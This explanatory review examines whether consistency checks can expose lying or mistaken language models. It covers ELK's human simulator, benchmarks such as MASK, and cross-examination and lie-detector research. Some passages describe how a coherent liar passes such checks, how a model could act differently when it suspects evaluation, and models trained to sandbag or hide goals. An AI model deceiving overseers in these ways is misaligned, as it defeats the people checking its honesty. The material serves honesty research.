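A liar is safest describing the false world that the examiner already believes in, because its answers will then agree with everything the examiner thinks they know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that ordinary training could produce a model that does this.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The people in charge want a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the predictor must account for this to forecast the video correctly. The system therefore contains the information, and the reporter could pass it on.

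People can train the reporter only on cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on such cases:

- The **direct translator** takes the predictor's picture of the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool a viewer. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

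Consistency checks don't help much here. The human simulator can also answer that nobody touched the camera and that the thief failed, because a person who trusted the video would think so. Its answers are as coherent as that person's beliefs. It also correctly answers every question the person could. If the trainers mislabel some cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores better in training than the honest reporter.

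The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so one idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with what happens in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video. Its answers would vary, and each set of answers would describe a single world, but usually not the real one.

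### Does lying coherently cost more?

An honest model only has to report what it believes, whereas a liar must also work out what its story implies. If that takes much more computation, training that rewards fast answers might favour honesty.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a game in which a bad reporter tries to look consistent under every check a person can apply. They suspect that the reporter always has a winning strategy, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to find the truth. In practice, people also need assumptions to choose between consistent stories, such as the assumption that simple models that worked in the past will keep working.

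They also argue that, for a sufficiently complicated system, lying this way could take less computation than honesty. It mostly requires a model of what humans believe, which doesn't grow as the AI learns more, while translating the AI's own knowledge into human terms may become harder as its knowledge grows. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives honesty a large advantage.

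In the example with three organs, a false list of three facts is as easy to store as a true one. Lying is harder when the facts are linked to others. A model that denies liver damage may have to explain why patients left the trial, why their blood tests changed and why the label carries a warning. An isolated fact has few such links, so a lie about it is easier to keep consistent. The Alignment Research Center's example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which has no bearing on most other questions. Consistency checks therefore work better against lies about well-connected facts than against lies about, for example, a private conversation that left no record.

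The difficulty of lying consistently also depends on the examiner. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a system can pass for something it isn't if it can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, but exhaustive questioning will expose any distinction it misses. For example, a liar that doesn't know the pancreas is a gland can't adjust its story to fit that fact, and an examiner who knows it would notice the inconsistency.

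The models that Hofstätter and colleagues trained were poor at keeping up a lie. One insisted that bananas are green. Asked to suggest a fruit for a girl who likes yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, which fit that claim. But when an artist wanted a splash of yellow in a still life, it chose the banana. In the same project, ordinary models became more consistent with size. The original GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 with extra computation per answer exceeded 90% on both of the project's small tests. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to neutral questions. Neither result measures how well models keep up a lie, but a model that can keep track of what follows from its beliefs can probably also keep track of what follows from a lie.

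### Beliefs that never show

The most fundamental objection is to the second premise. On some views of belief, a model that made the same assertions in every possible situation would have no hidden belief to lie about.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a view of this kind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If a model always behaves as though M is harmless, people can best predict its behaviour by treating it as believing that M is harmless, so it would be mistaken rather than lying.

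They applied this reasoning to Google's model Gemini, giving it a system prompt that said it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. By contrast, when prompts from the MASK benchmark assigned Gemini a character, it nearly always dropped the character after a single message telling it to stop role-playing.

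One reply is that behaviour includes actions as well as answers. A model might tell patients that M is harmless while ordering extra liver tests for them, and its actions would then reveal that it believes otherwise. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only chats gives little evidence of this kind, because its actions are also words. An examiner who can record other actions can compare them with the model's assertions, which is still a consistency check, but on richer traces.

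Another reply is that belief may depend on something other than behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what the system believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts the statement once the examiner removes whatever was pushing it to deny it.
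- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by taking the statement to be true.

The last kind concerns the model's history, which can differ between two models that give identical answers. But training is not a reliable guide to belief either. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on invented documents implanted the intended belief only some of the time.

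Hofstätter and colleagues propose a behavioural test that compares a model's answers with what it has just read. They give the model a passage, ask about it, then change the passage and ask again. Suppose the question is whether John's car is blue:

| Answer when the passage implies that it is blue | Answer when the passage implies that it isn't | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Not blue | Honest |
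| Not blue | Blue | Lying |
| Blue | Blue | Cannot tell |
| Not blue | Not blue | Cannot tell |

The test catches a model whose lies change with the facts it reads. It gives no result for a model that tells the same story whatever it reads, as a determined liar would. One suggestion for such cases is to look at the model's choices, such as whether it recommends a banana or an apple to someone whose doctor has told him to eat more potassium.

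Even if the behavioural view is right, it doesn't help the examiner much. On that view, a perfectly consistent liar is a perfectly consistent model with false beliefs, but its answers are still false and can still pass the consistency check.

### Two ways to score honesty

Benchmarks for honesty differ in how they treat consistency. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, count it as a part of honesty, alongside knowing the limits of one's knowledge and not deceiving. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, in ten scenarios, of which four concern consistency:

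- **Prompt format:** the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when capitals, spaces and separators in the prompt change.
- **Demonstration format:** how much accuracy falls when the prompt contains worked examples in which the right answer is always option A.
- **Open questions:** how often the model agrees that its own earlier answer was reasonable.
- **Multiple choice:** how often it keeps its answer after a user objects and suggests a wrong one.

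A liar that keeps its false claims consistent can do very well on these measures. If it gives a wrong answer in every prompt format, the gap between its best and worst accuracy is zero, which is the ideal score. It can also endorse its own false answers and refuse to change them when a user objects. An honest model that is unsure and gives way to the user loses points, although changing one's mind isn't dishonest. The combined consistency score is also relative to the nine models tested, because the benchmark rescales each measure so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

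Chern and colleagues score deception separately from consistency, so a lie told consistently can still show up in their other scenarios. But in one of those scenarios the model plays a werewolf in a party game, and the benchmark counts it as lying when it denies being one, even though denying it is part of the game.

The MASK benchmark doesn't reward consistency in itself. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. They use the consistency of a model's neutral answers only to establish its belief. They keep 500 of the benchmark's 1,500 examples private to detect models that have trained on the public ones. A judge model reads each reply and records which version of the fact the reply asserts, if any.

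In their results from early 2025, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was plainly honest more than 46% of the time. The cases that were neither lies nor honest were evasions or showed no consistent belief. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic results matched the hand labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether the answers it gave under pressure were truthful, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. That check fails when a model won't admit to a lie, as with the model that reaffirmed its claim about square apples.

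The liar with a coherent false world passes MASK because the benchmark treats the false story as the model's belief. Its low accuracy score makes it look like a model with mistaken beliefs. On yes-or-no facts, the model that reverses every answer also passes. Either its neutral answers agree with its answer under pressure, or its neutral answers contradict each other and the benchmark assigns it no belief that a lie could contradict. MASK does catch a model that is honest when asked neutrally and lies under the kinds of pressure the benchmark includes.

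MASK may also count a model as lying when it isn't. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security incident and must answer the President's questions. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions such as "I snap to attention" and assured the President that all was secure. MASK would count this as a lie, although Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid obvious role-play. But when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how realistic the prompts were, most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. For many MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. A model that lies only to people it thinks are real could therefore do well on the benchmark.

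## The consistently mistaken model

A perfect honesty test would fail the sales chatbot but pass the model that trusted the manufacturer's early reports about M, because that model's assertions match its beliefs. Reading those beliefs directly from the model's internal numbers would only reveal the same false claim.

Consistency checks can still catch such a model if false beliefs tend to be unstable, and many error detectors rely on this. *Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector based on the premise that a model's false answers change more easily than its true ones. A model that has learned when a treaty was signed gives the same date every time, while one that has not will often give a different false date on each attempt. This premise is plausible, but some false answers never change.

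### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model keeps making it. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and used a program to check whether the answers implied each other. They classified a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

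They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So a detector that looks for varying answers misses a growing share of the errors as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and a larger one gets 15 wrong, and each makes 10 self-consistent errors. The detector would miss those 10, which are a third of the small model's errors and two thirds of the larger model's.

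One such detector uses semantic entropy. It draws several answers to a question, ten in this study, and groups them by meaning. If a share p_c of the answers falls in group c, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of 2.30. The detector treats high entropy as a sign of error.

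Tan and colleagues tested it and other detectors on four models. The scores below are the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each score is averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
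| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's internal numbers | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors that did not vary between samples. Some correct answers vary a little, so semantic entropy's score fell below 0.5. The drop in the other detectors is more informative, since none of them compares samples. The classifiers held up best, but they need training on questions with known answers.

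For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a classifier judged the answer from the second model's internal numbers. Tan and colleagues tried this because models rarely shared self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions.

### Trying to unsettle a wrong answer

Repeating a prompt tests an answer in only one setting. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled each model 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with such sentences in front, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. The smaller the shift, the more credible they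 considered the answer.

They compared this signal with agreement among repeated samples, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's own stated confidence. The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as before, averaged over 16 models.

| Questions | Added context | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
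| Facts in long answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Added context did best in every row, though often by a small margin, and stated confidence was almost useless. Paraphrasing the question did worse than repeating it, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to paraphrases that change the meaning.

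In high-school statistics, where every method performed close to chance, they found a cluster of questions that models answered consistently but wrongly. They suggest that misconceptions shared across models cause this, and warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong." A model that guessed evenly among four options with or without the extra sentence would also look credible, because the signal measures how much the distribution shifts.

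Checks based on paraphrase and negation put more pressure on an answer. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built one called MetaQA:

1. The model gives a short answer to a question.
2. It writes several rewordings and several negations of that answer.
3. It judges each of these separately as a fact, replying yes, no or not sure.
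4. Each rejected rewording and each accepted negation scores 1, each "not sure" scores 0.5, and the rest score 0. MetaQA flags the answer as false if the average is at least 0.5.

When asked how much of their brains people typically use, one model gave the popular myth of 10%. It repeated this in most further samples, so SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares samples, gave the answer a suspicion score of only 0.2. MetaQA, which tests rewordings and negations of an answer, gave it 0.75 because the model rejected rewordings of its own claim. The score was this high even though one negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", was faulty and restated the myth.

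On average across three question sets, MetaQA caught 50% of GPT-4o's false answers, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT, and about 70% of the answers MetaQA flagged were false. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, 18% of GPT-4o's answers were false, and the published rates imply that about 11% of the answers MetaQA didn't flag were also false. Passing is therefore some evidence that an answer is true, but not much given that the check uses about 15 times as many tokens as the answer alone.

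### When agreement is evidence of truth

Coherentist philosophers hold that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson 2025, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) describes an old objection that many incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent. The coherent answer sheets about M's effects on three organs are an example.

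In 1946 C. I. Lewis compared coherence to the testimony of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". The witnesses could have told many false stories, so they are unlikely to have told the same one by chance.

Suppose ten people, including Smith, are equally likely to have committed a crime. Each of two witnesses names the culprit 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. If Smith is guilty, both name Smith with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If Smith is innocent, each names Smith with probability 0.3/9, or 1/30. When both name Smith, then,

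$$P(\text{Smith guilty}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7^2}{0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.9 \times (1/30)^2} = 0.98$$

If one witness's testimony makes a name 70% likely to be correct, hearing the same name from that witness again leaves the probability at 70%, provided the witness would have repeated any answer, right or wrong.

Agreement is weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. If two independent doctors are each right 70% of the time and M is as likely as not to damage the liver, an answer they agree on is 84% likely to be right.

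Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent witnesses need no credibility of their own, because truth would eventually be the only explanation of their agreement. Olsson proved in 2002 that this argument fails under the usual definition of independence, on which one report affects the probability of another only through the facts. A witness whose report leaves the probability of Smith's guilt unchanged is as likely to name Smith when Smith is innocent as when Smith is guilty, so any number of such reports leaves the probability at 10%. Michael Huemer has since shown that BonJour's conclusion is compatible with other definitions of independence, but not that it follows from them.

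BonJour's claim is tempting because it is easy to assume, without noticing, that witnesses are somewhat reliable. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, discusses twenty witnesses who all name Smith and who seem as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Such a witness is right half the time, compared with 10% for someone who names one of the ten suspects at random. Two such witnesses who agree are right with probability 90%. A witness's testimony provides no evidence only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, because a liar can name any of nine wrong suspects.

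Agreement can also count against a claim. If each witness is right only 5% of the time, which is worse than picking a name at random, a name that two of them agree on has a 2.4% chance of being right. Language models may also do worse than chance on questions where a popular myth has displaced the truth.

### Why no coherence score can rank stories by truth

A more coherent story is not always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and credible and their reliability is held equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved this for every measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims.

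An invented example shows how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works. Two stories each contain three claims, and each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Story A has a 10% chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80% chance of containing three. Story B has a 90% chance of containing exactly two false claims. A separate witness reports each claim.

| How often witnesses report a false claim, relative to a true one | Chance that story A is all true | Chance that story B is all true |
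|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 40% | 31% |
| One twentieth as often | 95% | 98% |

Good witnesses rarely report two false claims, so having good witnesses helps story B more. A coherence score does not depend on the witnesses, so it must rank the stories the same way in both rows. That ranking is wrong in one row, or in both if it is a tie.

An examiner therefore can't infer the probability of truth from a consistency score without some idea of how reliable the model is. The proofs rule out a guarantee that higher coherence means higher probability, but the two may still tend to go together. Olsson cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for nearly all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. The correlations between consistency and forecasting accuracy are evidence of a similar tendency in models.

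### One model asked many times

Sampling one model fifteen times is more like questioning one witness fifteen times than questioning fifteen witnesses. The answers are sampled separately, but they all depend on what the model learned from the same training text. If the only text about a product was its manufacturer's early reports, all fifteen answers can repeat a mistake in those reports.

Agreement among samples still helps if the model varies more when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and gives the same answer in every sample on 60 of those. It is wrong on the other 30 and consistent on 10 of them. Its consistent answers are then right 86% of the time (60 of 70), compared with 70% for all its answers. But increasing the number of samples from 15 to 1,500 would not catch the 10 consistent errors.

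Rewording a question can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrase, and Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question usually changed models' answers more than repeating it did. Asking about negations and logical consequences tests whether the model applies its belief in other forms. A model that believes M is harmless, and works out correctly what follows, passes all these tests because they rely only on its own answers.

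### Different models trained on similar text

A second model provides a more independent check, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. Two models sold by different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

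These results are compatible with the 9.6% overlap Tan and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all questions one model consistently got wrong, including many the other may have got right. If the second model were wrong on 16% of them and made the same mistake in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%.

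The example of the two witnesses shows how much shared errors matter. The table assumes that each is still right 70% of the time.

| How the witnesses' errors are related | Chance that the name they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 98% |
| When both are wrong, they pick the same name 60% of the time | 90% |
| The same, and when one is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time instead of 30% | 84% |
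| One witness copies the other half the time and otherwise answers independently | 79% |
| One witness always copies the other | 70% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge other models' answers. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the panel was worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated sources gives the same result:

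$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

By this formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones. The errors were even more strongly related among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Panels may still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares votes among different models with votes among samples from one model, and identifies weakly correlated errors as the decisive condition for a panel to help. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, points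 out that varied estimates aren't enough, because they can still err in the same direction.

Shared errors are harder to measure in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 settled questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training text as one explanation. But it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters always answered 0.5, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no misconception. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the models' beliefs have in common.

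Shared errors also affect an examiner who uses a second model in place of an answer key. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models by marking right answers as wrong. If the examiner's second model had also learned about M from the manufacturer's early reports, it would mark "M cannot damage the liver" as correct.

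## Cross-examination and strategic interviewing

An examiner who does not know the correct answers can still choose which questions to ask and in what order. Lawyers and police officers have long relied on this. A cross-examining lawyer asks about the details and consequences of a witness's story, hoping that two answers will contradict each other. Psychologists have tested how well such methods work on people, and researchers have adapted them to language models.

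### Consistency as a cue to lying in people

People who judge from a speaker's behaviour alone tell lies from truths 54% of the time, according to a large meta-analysis that *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* cites. Liars show few outward signs, so psychologists began to design interviews that make liars and truth-tellers answer differently. In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime and deny it, while others do something innocent and describe it truthfully. An interviewer can look for four kinds of consistency, each with a rough counterpart for language models:

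| Kind | What the interviewer compares | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | Details of a single account | Answers in one conversation |
| Between-statement | Accounts the same person gives at different times | Answers in fresh conversations |
| Within-group | Accounts of people questioned separately | Answers from several copies or models |
| Statement-evidence | An account and facts from elsewhere | Answers to known-answer questions |

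*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Within a single statement, liars were slightly less consistent than truth-tellers. The averages differed by 0.22 standard deviations, so if both groups' scores follow bell curves, a random liar is less consistent than a random truth-teller about 56% of the time. The effect was fragile and came mainly from rare outright contradictions. For consistency between statements, the results strongly favoured no difference.

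Liars prepare a story and repeat it, whereas truth-tellers rely on memory, which loses some details and recovers others. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice, with different prompts. Details that appeared in both accounts were 95% accurate, those left out the second time were 93% accurate, and those added the second time were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were rare, but only 49% of them were accurate. An interviewer should therefore worry about contradictions and mostly ignore gaps and additions.

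This finding may not carry over to models, because an honest model's weights don't change between two fresh conversations. Fading memory therefore can't explain a contradiction between them, although sampling and wording can still change the model's answers.

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, designed an interview to defeat liars who repeat the same story. Guilty and innocent volunteers all claimed to have spent their time on the same innocent activities. The interviewer asked about central and peripheral details, demanded quick replies, and asked again a week later without warning. The liars' answers were less consistent than the truth-tellers' and also more evasive, which an interviewer counting only contradictions would have missed.

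### Questions that liars don't expect

Liars rehearse answers to the questions they foresee. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, pairs of people either had lunch together in a restaurant or only pretended to. An interviewer questioned each person alone. Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs, but only on questions they hadn't expected, such as where things were in the restaurant. Agreement on these questions and on drawings of the layout was enough to correctly classify up to 80% of people as lying or honest.

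Unexpected questions are less effective with one person interviewed repeatedly. Mac Giolla and Granhag (2015) and Granhag and colleagues (2016) interviewed liars and truth-tellers three times, using both expected and unexpected questions. They predicted that liars would be less consistent on the unexpected ones, but the results didn't support this. In other experiments, switching between words and drawings has worked better, perhaps because a memorised sentence is little help in drawing a floor plan.

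Questions about obscure details can favour liars. The review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* notes that most research on lying groups has looked for disagreement between members interviewed separately. The thesis *Come lie with me* studied suspects and the witnesses who supported their alibis. Both truthful and lying pairs agreed less on less noticeable details, but agreement fell considerably more among the truthful pairs. A likely reason is that honest people notice different things, while liars have only the story they agreed on.

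### Holding back the evidence

Suppose police find a suspect's fingerprint on a shop's till. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprint at the start, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for it. If the interviewer first asks where the suspect was that day, a guilty suspect may deny entering the shop, which the fingerprint then contradicts. An innocent customer has no reason to leave out the visit. Psychologists call this technique the strategic use of evidence.

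Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, tested the timing of disclosure with 58 suspects and 116 observers who judged them. Later experiments mostly support strategic disclosure. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, especially when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. The review also found signs of small-study effects, where small experiments report larger effects than big ones, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

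Training also appears to matter. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. Those first taught when to reveal their evidence were 85.4% accurate, compared with 56.1% for the rest. These figures fit 35 and 23 correct judgements out of 41 each, so the gap is large but the sample is small.

A liar who learns of the evidence late can change the story to fit it, but the new story contradicts the old one. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, another thesis, found that liars' tactics may protect one kind of consistency while weakening another, and advises interviewers to look at all kinds together. Late disclosure requires facts that the suspect doesn't know the interviewer has. For a model, the equivalent is the same secret known-answer questions that constrain a consistent liar.

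### One model questioning another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) automated cross-examination in *LM vs LM*. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, tests it. The same model can play both roles if given different instructions.

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the examinee answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
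3. The examiner calls the claim correct or incorrect. If it does neither, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the program rejects the claim.

An examination took six or seven questions on average. In one, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The word "god" may have contributed to the contradiction, since the examinee also called Hera the goddess of marriage.

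The table gives results for GPT-3 as both the examiner and the model being examined, on up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The scores are F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that were false with the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The third column gives the score for an examiner that rejects every claim, calculated from the share of claims that are false.

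| Questions | False claims | Reject everything | Best other method | One examination | Majority of three | No follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in facts (LAMA) | 20.2% | 33.6 | 56.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.8% | 41.0 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| User queries (Natural Questions) | 49.9% | 66.6 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 78.0 | 68.3 |
| Entity facts (PopQA) | 56.1% | 71.9 | 64.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

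Cross-examination beat the other methods, such as asking "Are you sure?", on every dataset. But on PopQA, a single examination scored about the same as rejecting every claim. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a weaker model that got about three-quarters of the PopQA claims wrong, even a majority vote over several examinations scored 82.5, while rejecting every claim scored roughly 86.

Cohen and colleagues argue that follow-up questions matter, because the score on user queries fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. However, the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination scored 68.5. If the test without follow-ups also used single examinations, nearly all of the fall came from dropping the majority vote, and follow-ups added 0.2 to 3.9 points.

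The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had supported it with other false answers. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, and when questioned it added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each, but the examinee's answers are consistent with each other because both are true of a cube.

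### Unrelated questions after a lie

While LM vs LM looks for mistakes, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for lies, which it defines as wrong answers to questions that the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to lie. Its detector asks about other things because questions about the lie itself worked badly. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups and never confessed when asked "Did you just lie?"

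After a suspected lie, a program asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Twenty-four are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten are about facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and fourteen have no clear answer, including one in an invented language. Before each question, the program resets the conversation to the moment after the suspected lie, so no answer affects another. A logistic regression then weights the answers and combines them into a probability that the statement was a lie.

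The researchers fitted the weights on 1,792 honest and dishonest statements by GPT-3.5 and applied the detector unchanged to other cases. The table shows how often detectors using only one group of questions rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so 0.5 again means guessing.

| Source of the lies | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
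| GPT-3.5, told to lie | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie on one topic | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Models trained to lie | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna, told to lie | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The role-play cases are closest to the sales chatbot. In one, GPT-3.5 plays a pet shop salesperson who has to sell a breed of dog prone to illness, and it assures a buyer of the breed's "robust health". With all 48 questions, the detector scored 0.76 on the role-play cases and 0.42 on wrong suggestions. Using the probabilities of yes and no instead of the words raised the score on wrong suggestions to 0.74.

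Without checking for contradictions, the detector recognizes answers that models tend to give after lying. Those answers mostly reflect whether the model will go on lying. The detector's output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model's next answers would be lies. It raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model hadn't done so yet, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. Such a detector has little evidence for catching a model that tells one useful lie and is otherwise honest.

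### Asking a model about its own words

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared many methods in five settings at the AI company Anthropic. In two settings, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers under pressure, which came from MASK benchmark prompts in one and from the user revealing a harmful purpose in the other. In the other three, researchers had trained a Claude model to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, to obey encrypted instructions while denying it, or to pursue a hidden goal while denying it.

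The simplest lie-detection method is to show the model a quoted transcript of the conversation and ask whether the assistant said anything false. This scored 0.82 on average, on the same scale as the table above. The best method, which first trained the model on examples of honesty about other matters, scored 0.88. Methods that read the model's activations did worse. Quoting the transcript also worked better than asking the model in the same conversation whether it had lied, which is another reason to ask each question in a new conversation.

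The same kind of training made the models more honest to begin with. On average they answered honestly in 27% of cases without it, 52% with it, and 65% with both the training and a prompt encouraging honesty.

These results depend on a weakness in the models, some of which the researchers had trained to lie but not to defend their lies in every context. In a new context, the models often judged their own statements correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that coherent deception may not arise by default. They also say they put little effort into building a model that lies coherently, so the test leaves out the kind of liar that is hardest for consistency checks to catch.

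A tendency to find fault also produces false alarms. When the password-trained model wrote the user's next message, it criticised 77% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems but also 40% of the correct ones.

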